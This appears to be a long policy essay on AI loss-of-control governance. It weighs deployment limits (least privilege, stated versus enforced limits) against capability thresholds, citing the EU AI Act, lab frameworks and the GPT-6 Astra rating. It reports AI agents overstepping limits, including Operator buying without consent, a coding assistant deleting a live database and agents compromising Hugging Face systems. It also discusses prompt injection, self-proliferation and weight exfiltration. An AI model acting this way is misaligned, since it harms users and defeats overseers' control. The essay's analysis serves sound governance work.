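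The final settings make the earlier leak much less likely. The assistant can no longer search the file system for a contract, and a person sees the attachment before it can go to the wrong client. The settings also make the assistant less useful, because it cannot look up what a client agreed to last month in a different thread, and someone has to read every reply.

The example has two gaps. Removing internet access does not isolate the assistant, because it could still email someone outside the office and ask them to look something up or buy something. Only the approval step would prevent this. Stix and colleagues also say that they leave out deliberate attacks. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into an email in the hope that the assistant will follow them. An inbox assistant has to read text from strangers, so a real review would need to cover such attacks. Several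 of the settings would still help. For example, an injected instruction to forward all the client contracts would do little damage if the assistant could see only one thread and one folder.

### Stated and enforced limits

The office could apply almost every setting in the table through either a *stated limit*, an instruction that it expects the system to obey, or an *enforced limit*, a technical barrier outside the system. For example, it could write "never delete messages" in the assistant's prompt, or its administrator could give the assistant a login without permission to delete, so that the mail server refuses the request. The assistant would normally behave the same way under both. But if it misreads its instructions, or a stranger's email contains new ones, it might try to delete messages, and only the enforced limit would stop it.

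A stated limit is only as reliable as the system's tendency to follow instructions. That tendency is a propensity, so relying on stated limits means relying on one of the intrinsic factors that the DAP framework was supposed to work around. Training a system to respect a limit does not solve this. OpenAI trained its agent Operator to ask for consent before making a purchase, but Stix and colleagues cite a case in which Operator bought something without asking, for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option. A barrier in the payment system would have stopped the purchase whatever Operator tended to do.

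Stix and colleagues define a permission both as authority and as what the developers enable, so it is unclear which kind of limit they mean. An office that adds a sentence to the prompt has restricted the permission in the first sense, and can tick the box, but has restricted nothing in the second. Other passages suggest that they mean enforced limits. They worry that future systems will get around the "blockers" that the framework puts in place, and most of the fixes in the inbox example are easiest to imagine as technical ones. But the office could implement the approval step either as an instruction to ask first or as a mail server that holds each message until someone approves it. The checklist has no question about how the organisation will enforce a limit, and a regulator who borrowed it should add one.

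Least privilege can control which tools a system uses much more precisely than what it says with them. A mail server can block deletions, but it cannot easily detect whether a reply reveals something the client should not know. The server's permission to send mail therefore covers any text. To limit content, the office has to choose between an instruction, a filter that will make mistakes, and a person who reads each message.

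### Laws that regulate by use

Several laws already regulate AI according to its use, although they address deployment context more than affordances or permissions. The largest is the European Union's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses that include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The Act also classes AI as high-risk when it is part of certain products already subject to safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery. It allows these uses but imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. According to Pinsent Masons' *Law delaying EU's 'high-risk' AI rules finalised*, the rules affect businesses that provide, deploy, import or distribute high-risk systems, so they affect more than the developer of the underlying model.

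The Act's high-risk uses differ from Apollo's high-stakes deployments. An unfair hiring system can seriously harm the people it rejects, but it is unlikely to set off a rapid cascade of failures. Only one of Apollo's three classes, critical infrastructure, is on the Act's high-risk list. AI research and development is not on it, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

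The high-risk duties are law but do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

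This precedent casts some doubt on the claim that policymakers can act on deployment now and on models later. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have already begun to apply, so in Europe the rules about models came first. The comparison is not entirely fair to Apollo, because the high-risk rules demand much more than least privilege, and a company can remove an agent's unnecessary access without waiting for them. But listing the high-risk uses was evidently quicker than bringing the rules for them into force. The Act's bans on certain practices also apply already, which suggests that a ban is easier to start enforcing than a long set of conditions.

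American states have passed narrower rules. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Colorado's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but as of March 2026 the state had delayed its provisions until at least June. Restrictions on facial recognition are closer to the DAP framework's idea of refusing a use. Massachusetts restricts how its police may use the technology, and some cities, including Minneapolis, have banned government agencies from using it. Such a ban specifies a use and a deployer, so nobody has to test the software to know whether an agency has broken it. All these rules deal with discrimination or privacy, though, and none was a response to loss of control.

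*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, would go much further. It suggests that the United States Congress designate certain government functions as "Protected Use Cases" and prohibit AI in them by default. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments. To use an AI system for one of these, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary law approving that particular deployment, leaving the ban in place for every other system.

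The proposal would describe the system, its safeguards and its test results, and specify who may operate it, for which purposes, and which later changes are allowed. For example, Congress could approve security fixes in advance but forbid the agency to adapt the software for a riskier use. It could also begin with a small deployment and expand it later, or make the approval lapse if the agency ignored a condition. O'Keefe would exempt testing and development, since agencies could not otherwise produce anything for Congress to assess. "Narrow" AI systems would probably also be exempt because they are less likely to displace civil servants on a large scale. Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

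| Rule | What it limits | Who must act | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Deployment context | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors | Yes, but the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Massachusetts restrictions on facial recognition | Deployment context | Police | Yes |
| Protected Use Cases | Deployment context and permissions, with a review of the system itself | The president proposes and Congress approves | No, it is only a proposal |

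Congress shows little sign of taking this up soon. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm last updated on 3 August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked Congress might hold up useful technology, but replies that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in large defence purchases.

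O'Keefe is mainly worried about people abusing AI systems that obey them. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, and they have reasons to, such as the fear of prosecution, but an agency could build AI systems that never refuse. Least privilege offers little protection against this abuse, because an official who uses a surveillance system against political opponents may have every permission the system requires. O'Keefe therefore wants a decision-maker outside the executive branch, whereas Stix and colleagues leave most decisions to the deployer. The same reasoning would apply to a grid operator whose mistakes mainly harm other people.

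His plan also considers intrinsic factors. The use determines whether a deployment needs approval, but Congress would then examine the particular system, including whether it has good "character" in situations the law does not cover. O'Keefe thinks legislators could judge specific claims about one system far more easily than write a general test in advance. To help them, he proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, whose staff would need the expertise to measure what a model can do and what it tends to do.

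## The case for governing by capability

Under O'Keefe's plan, Congress would examine an AI system after the president had chosen its use. Supporters of capability rules would examine the system earlier, while its developer still has it, and use the results to determine which safeguards it needs wherever it is deployed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for this. It noted that many proposed rules, such as the high-risk list in the draft AI Act, dealt with particular deployment contexts, and argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could do harm even in a use that looked low-risk. It said regulators should be able to assess both the use and the model, but concentrated on the model.

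### How a capability threshold works

A developer starts with a threat model for some severe harm, works out which abilities the system would need, and designs tests for them. It also decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model reaches that level of ability.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb for testing, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. By extreme harm they mean something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like the refund shop, the developer doesn't have to estimate the probability of misbehaviour. They would have developers test weaker models before a large training run, then test again during the run and before release. Bad enough results would delay or stop the run.

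OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts the idea into practice for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. The cybersecurity thresholds work roughly like this (a *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about):

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
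| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Strong security, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

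According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to deploy. AI Lab Watch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI never specified how confident it had to be in its safeguards, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

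Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Stix and colleagues note that the company has committed to assessing capabilities that could help a system "undermine human control".

OpenAI's framework also lends some support to Apollo. OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet several criteria, one of which is that they can be measured. Autonomous replication, long-range autonomy and the ability to undermine safeguards did not qualify in 2025, so OpenAI listed them separately for further research, although they are among the capabilities most relevant to loss of control. Self-improvement does have thresholds, partly because OpenAI fears that very fast AI research could outrun human oversight. But the most developed thresholds mostly cover risks other than loss of control.

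### What a system cannot do

If a model cannot find security flaws in software, it cannot find them whether it is deployed in an inbox, a bank or a power station. A developer that shows a model lacks this ability has ruled out one kind of harm in every deployment, including those nobody has thought of yet. No deployment setting protects as widely as this, and the refund shop's limit, for example, protects only that shop.

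Developers have relied heavily on this argument. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly allows a developer's case for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations" when sabotage by AI systems first becomes a plausible risk.

The argument is sound, but its premise is hard to establish and doesn't stay true for long. A model that fails a test without tools may pass it with them, which is why OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented" model. Shevlane and colleagues add that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a skill that the model lacks. The developer therefore has to test the model with the best help it is likely to get, and that help will keep improving after the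 test. The next model may have the missing skill itself. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by September it had one that it rated Critical.

A more basic limitation is that inability rules out only harms that require skill. A system that is bad at balancing supply and demand on a power grid can still black out a region if someone puts it in charge of the grid. The coding assistant that wiped a live database needed only the ability to delete. Shevlane and colleagues leave harm from incompetence out of their proposal because they consider ordinary tests of accuracy and reliability more relevant to it. Stix and colleagues include such pure malfunctions. A *less* capable system may well be more dangerous in these cases, and a capability threshold would let it through.

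People who favour regulating deployment settings can also reply that a model's inability to cause serious harm protects the public only from the models that need the least restraint. Once a model crosses the capability threshold, its developer has to rely on other safeguards.

### A few developers and a great many deployments

It is easier to oversee a dozen companies than every office, shop and ministry that uses their models. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Developers also know more about their models than most deployers could. Shevlane and colleagues say there is no substitute for a developer's own testing, because its researchers understand the design and have deeper access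 than outsiders usually get. When a developer fixes a fault in a model it hosts, every customer gets the fix.

A small number of companies may still be hard to govern, because they compete with one another. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The companies also do much of the assessment themselves. Williams and Freund say that, for now, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another company officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers "highly capable" models, which is a very high bar, and has been significantly redacted by Anthropic.

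The gap in numbers is also smaller than it looks. A regulator who followed Apollo would concentrate on high-stakes deployments, and a country has far fewer grid operators than offices. Those operators know things that no developer does, such as which hospitals share a substation. For ordinary offices, a regulator could limit deployment through the developer, which could ship its assistant with narrow permissions already set.

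### Models that nobody's permissions bind

The argument about stolen and openly released models is harder for Apollo to answer. Anyone with a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on their own machines if they have enough computing power. That person is then the deployer, and a thief who wants to attack a water company will not limit the model's access.

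A capability rule can apply before anyone outside the developer has a copy of the model. Shevlane and colleagues call avoiding the training of dangerous models the first line of defence, and they want strong security for any that developers do train. Anthropic recommends that all developers whose models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For the more serious weapons threshold, Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly at Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. This is a recommendation, though, and Anthropic commits itself to less.

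A similar problem could arise without theft. Shevlane and colleagues list self-proliferation as a dangerous capability, which includes a model breaking out of its local environment and copying its own weights elsewhere. The deployer's permissions would no longer restrict a model that did this, so this gap matters for loss of control as well as misuse.

Capability rules have less reach than their supporters sometimes imply when model weights are stolen or openly released. Many of the safeguards that a threshold triggers, such as filters on questions and answers, monitoring and customer checks, run on the developer's servers and would not come with a stolen copy. The model's trained refusals would, but someone with the weights can often train them away. For open release, a capability finding is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether to release the weights at all. That decision is hard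 to undo because a developer can withdraw a hosted model if someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Open models also have legitimate users. A hospital that downloads a model to keep patient records on its own servers can apply least privilege as easily as it could to a hosted model, and its settings still protect against accidents. Such settings can't restrain someone who intends harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor would look to defences at the target, such as the water company's own security.

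### Harm that needs no permissions

Suppose a chatbot has no internet access, files or tools, and can only answer its user. There are almost no permissions left to remove under the principle of least privilege. If the chatbot can explain to a would-be terrorist how to produce a biological weapon, the danger is in the text of its answers, and an organisation reviewing the deployment might think it is only a homework helper.

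Capability thresholds handle this case much better because they measure what the text would enable a person to do. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it would meaningfully help a "novice" (someone with basic technical training) create a known threat. Anthropic has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. It responds with classifiers (separate models that check for dangerous content) and exempts some trusted users.

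Apollo's supporters could fairly point out that these responses are partly extrinsic. The user's identity is arguably part of the deployment context, and an exemption for a vetted laboratory works much like a permission. Governments can also control materials and equipment, since advice alone doesn't make a weapon. But the company still has to find out that this chatbot needs such restrictions when another with the same affordances does not, and it will not learn that from the list of affordances.

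The better reply is that the Playbook is about loss of control, and a chatbot that follows a terrorist's instructions is under human control. The argument therefore barely weakens the DAP framework as a response to loss of control, but it should worry legislators who hope to use the framework against severe AI risks in general.

### What happened when OpenAI's model reached Critical

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a recent test of whether a threshold changes what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model the company had rated Critical.

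In automated tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In work led by experts, it also built an attack that, when a well-defended browser opened a web page, broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer.

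OpenAI put Astra under its strictest security requirements and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training, but the threshold was not the only reason for it. OpenAI also cites an incident in July, when its agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. The expanded monitoring of Astra is easier to attribute to the threshold. OpenAI's existing rule for models of similar strength covered only training and tests, but once the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it began to monitor all use of the model with tools.

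The Hugging Face incident complicates the case for thresholds. The harm came from agents that had a route to somebody else's computers but had not triggered the highest level of protection, because Astra was not involved and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical.

OpenAI's response was also milder than its framework might suggest. The 2025 text calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Yet work that met the new security requirements continued, including some of Astra's training. This may be consistent with the text if OpenAI considered those requirements the missing standard, but OpenAI made that judgment itself.

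OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but restrict its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It would then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people doing defensive work. In November, OpenAI gave the same "Critical" rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI released the model first to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access within weeks.

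In both cases, a finding about an intrinsic factor led to extrinsic limits. OpenAI measured a model's capability, then restricted who could use the model and which networks and tools it could reach during development, and monitored it more closely. OpenAI also worked on the model itself. In tests that tried to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, which helps explain why OpenAI also wanted limits outside the model. The threshold mainly served to identify which model needed those limits.

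### What happened when Anthropic's pledge became expensive

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

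Anthropic's main reason was competition. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else. It also promises to delay if all its serious competitors can show strong safety measures that it does not yet match. A later revision confirms that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

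Anthropic's policy changed less than the headlines suggested. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. In the new version, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, but came to think it was better to be honest about competitive constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow.

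If crossing a capability threshold triggers very costly safeguards or a pause, the developer has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed it. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one: AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The change shows how easily a company can move a threshold that it wrote for itself, though it does not prove that Anthropic raised the threshold because its models were approaching it.

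Companies can also leave a capability out of their policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Six months later, OpenAI was holding back work on Astra because of its cyber capabilities. If Anthropic had built the same model, its policy would have had no cybersecurity threshold to apply.

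Anthropic and OpenAI both now seem to be relying less on fixed lists of safeguards. Anthropic says such lists proved too rigid for future models, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. This approach is more flexible, but a regulator would find an argument harder to check than a list.

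### Laws that start from the model

A law can remove a company's freedom to ignore or rewrite the rule, but it needs a trigger that a court can apply. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training begins, without testing the model's capabilities.

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act uses training compute as a proxy and presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include test results and the number of business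 users. Providers of designated or presumed models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which has them define tiers of risk by what a model can do.

California's SB 53 relies on compute more rigidly. It covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its main duties on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but they choose the thresholds themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, uses the same compute and revenue figures and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also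 bases its rules on the model rather than its use.

The American threshold is ten times the European one, so a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but fall outside the Californian law. Neither threshold marks a point at which models become dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers make progress through better algorithms as well as greater scale, so the same amount of compute produces more capability each year. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a small but dangerous model, and it will also include some large models that are not very capable, so it works best for deciding which developers to examine.

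After that, the American laws depend largely on what the developers have written. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI says some practices in its Preparedness Framework go beyond current legal requirements. That voluntary framework contains the Critical threshold that OpenAI applied to Astra.

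## The case for judging both kinds of factor together

After OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, it restricted who could use the model and what the model could reach. Neither the rating nor a list of the building's access settings would have been enough on its own to work out how much harm Astra might do in a particular office or power station. Some researchers argue that risk is a property of the combination of a system and its setting, so policymakers have to judge the two together.

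In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view of loss of control. They describe three conditions that would allow a severe case. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm. Even for a system with worrying capabilities and propensities, they write, the likelihood and severity of losing control "depend heavily" on where and how people deploy it.

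They name three features of the environment that matter most. *Criticality* is the importance of whatever the system interacts with, such as an energy grid or a cloud computing platform. *Access* is roughly what Apollo calls affordances, and *permissions* means the same as in the Playbook. For example, a system with access to cloud infrastructure might be able to copy out a model's weights, while a customer service chatbot could not.

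The overlap arises because Bengio and colleagues took the three features from the Playbook, whose lead author, Charlotte Stix, was also in their writing group. Their agreement shows that Apollo's categories have reached a wider audience, but it is not independent evidence for them. Bengio and colleagues also stop short of Apollo's recommendation, leaving open whether there should be rules on access and permissions and warning that keeping AI out of critical environments may mean losing some of its benefits.

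If a severe loss of control needs all three conditions, removing any one of them should prevent it. A developer could work on the first two and a deployer on the third, but the words "can gain" make the third condition depend on the first. For example, a chatbot without a cloud account is harmless in this respect only if it cannot persuade an employee to give it one.

### Accidents as failures of control

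Safety engineers have an older version of this argument. Nancy Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* sets out STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an approach that treats safety as a matter of control. A controller gives commands to a process and uses feedback to try to keep it within safe limits. An accident happens when that control is inadequate, which can occur even if every component works as designed. For instance, accurate feedback might arrive too late.

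Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this approach to AI. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method for finding hazards that goes with STAMP. Their worked case is a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags possible bomb plots to a human officer. The analysis has four steps:

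1. Identify the losses and hazards. Here the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified.
2. Model who controls what. Human overseers sample both flagged and unflagged messages and compare the agent's flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent or change the terms it looks for.
3. List the ways in which a control action could be unsafe. The overseers might fail to act, act when they shouldn't, act too late, or act for the wrong length of time, perhaps by putting a faulty agent back into service too soon.
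4. Work out why each of these might happen. The overseers might miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples. They might add a search term and unexpectedly make the agent worse at detecting everything else. They might also depend on the agent so much that they keep using it despite its mistakes.

Neither approach in the previous sections handles this case well. The agent's main job is to flag messages, so even if the agency removed every other permission, a bomb could still go off because the agent missed a message. A capability threshold wouldn't help much, since a weak model would fall well below it and probably miss more plots. Apollo's review might well identify the use as high-stakes, but least privilege would do little to make it safer. The most useful precaution is to check a sample of the unflagged messages, which neither changes the model nor limits its access.

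Barrett and colleagues also compiled a table of causes that other organisations could use as prompts for their own analyses. Several involve the controller's *process model*, or beliefs about how the system works. A controller who underestimates an AI system may use safeguards designed for weaker systems, while one who overestimates it may rely on it for work it cannot do. Barrett and colleagues treat granting access as a control action and attribute unsafe grants to the controller's mistaken beliefs. If they are right, people need some understanding of a system to set its permissions well.

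The study gives good reasons to look at the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show that doing so prevents accidents. Barrett and colleagues considered one simple arrangement, in which people oversee a process that contains an AI system, and they examined it only during operation. They left out malicious users and interactions among several AI agents. They did not compare STPA with other methods and say their table is not exhaustive.

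Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, move the focus even further from the AI system. They argue that the Playbook, like much other work, discusses losing control without defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and *requisite variety*, or enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A grid operator's requisite variety would depend both on how fast an AI system acts and on how many switches the operator can still reach.

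Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption is enough. The drawback is that the definition is so broad. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control, in their sense, has existed for a long time, and a legislator would struggle to write a rule about something so common.

### What a reviewer has to know about the system

Stix and colleagues tell reviewers to consider every action that an affordance could enable. This brings capability back into the review, because an affordance enables an action only if the system can perform it.

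Suppose a firm is choosing between a weak and a strong model for an assistant that handles invoices. The assistant could only read and summarise invoices, or it could also run code on the firm's server. The hypothetical figures below show the most the assistant could cost the firm in a day.

| | Reads and summarises invoices | Also runs code on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | £2,000 | £50,000 |
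| Strong model | £2,000 | £5 million |

In the first column, the worst outcome is a misleading summary that makes the firm pay a bill late. In the second, the weak model might delete files by accident, while the strong one might find and exploit a flaw in the payment system. Permission to run code adds £48,000 to the worst loss with the weak model and £4,998,000 with the strong one. There is no correct way to divide the £5 million loss between the model and the setting, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area is due to its length.

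The table also shows that Apollo's approach works best in cases like an assistant that only summarises invoices, where the reviewer doesn't need to know which model the firm has chosen. If the assistant runs code, the reviewer has to find out which model it uses or assume the worst.

The reviewer's answer can also go out of date. In 2025, someone listing what an assistant might do with permission to write and run code could reasonably have left out breaking through a well-defended browser. Astra built an attack of that kind during OpenAI's expert-led tests in 2026. The old list would now be incomplete, even though the permission was the same. Stix and colleagues want organisations to repeat their reviews whenever the risk changes, but somebody has to be testing models to notice the change.

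### Where the system ends and its setting begins

Estimates of capability depend on the setting too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an AI agent has to work out without instructions. A *harness* is the software that connects the model to the test and determines, among other things, what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published Astra's results on two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long conversations so that less is lost.

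| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. It scored far higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher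 score, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction with Astra.

These details are easy to overlook. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, the improvement was about 55 percentage points, rather than the 92 implied by that comparison.

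The definition of capability assumes ideal conditions, so by that definition 99.9% seems closer to the truth and 62.7% seems an underestimate. Someone who favours capability rules could therefore reply that this is only a problem of measurement. But a claim about the model is then a claim about the best setup found so far, and a deployer may later find a better one.

The result is also a problem for deployment reviews. Suppose an office turns on retained reasoning for its inbox assistant. The assistant gets no new files, websites or permissions, so reviewers checking its affordances might record no change, but it could become much better at working through unfamiliar problems. The size of the improvement is unclear, since ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games and doesn't show how much a harness would change a model's ability to deceive people or break into computers.

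Apollo's own definition of an AI system makes the boundary harder to draw. In a footnote, Stix and colleagues include the model, retrieval databases (collections of documents that a system can look things up in) and "particular kinds of prompts". An office that deploys an assistant might write its standing instructions and load a database of past contracts. If both are part of the system, the deployer controls some intrinsic factors, because it is changing what the system can do and tends to do.

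The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw the line elsewhere. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". For a language model, they identify "the model" with the core mathematical function that takes in pieces of text and scores the possible next ones. They treat prompts, content filters and the surrounding software as background conditions, so the office's instructions are extrinsic on their account.

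Both definitions are reasonable, and Harding and Sharadin are open about having made a choice. But a law that made developers responsible for intrinsic factors and deployers responsible for extrinsic ones would assign the same prompt to different organisations depending on which definition it used. It would be more practical to assign responsibility to whoever can change the prompt, so the office should be responsible if it writes the prompt.

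### How much of Apollo's argument survives

When a system needs only narrow access, Apollo's approach does avoid most of the uncertainty about capabilities. The firm can keep its invoice assistant off the server without deciding whether the model is weak or strong, or whether memory is part of the system.

Even with broader access, the question about capability becomes easier. The firm has to know whether this model can break into this payment system, which a security team could investigate on a copy of the system. It doesn't have to know which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or at what level. A failed attempt would not prove that the model can't break in, but the firm would at least know what to test.

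The argument is much weaker when the work requires broad access. An agent that does AI research has to run code, and one that balances a power grid has to send commands to equipment. Removing unnecessary access still helps, but a capable system could do great damage with the access it needs, so policymakers cannot put off considering capability. These are among the high-stakes deployments that worry Apollo most.

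Judging every combination would take a lot of work, though. If organisations used 10 models in 1,000 high-stakes deployments, there could be 10,000 combinations to assess, and many would need reassessing after each update. Separating the model from its setting, even imperfectly, lets testers share some of the work.

### Granting authority in steps

One way to divide the work is to test the model first, then the complete system, and then give the system more authority as it builds up a record in a particular place. Eide and Holt (2026) propose this for robots in *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance, unrelated to ARC Prize).

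The proposal's central claim is that "capability is not permission". Watching a robot carry a tray in a demonstration tells a hospital something about what the robot can do, but not whether it should do so on a ward full of patients. An AI laboratory or benchmark group would first test the model, and an independent body would then assess the whole robot. Finally, the site's operator and a named responsible person would authorise one robot to do one type of task at one site.

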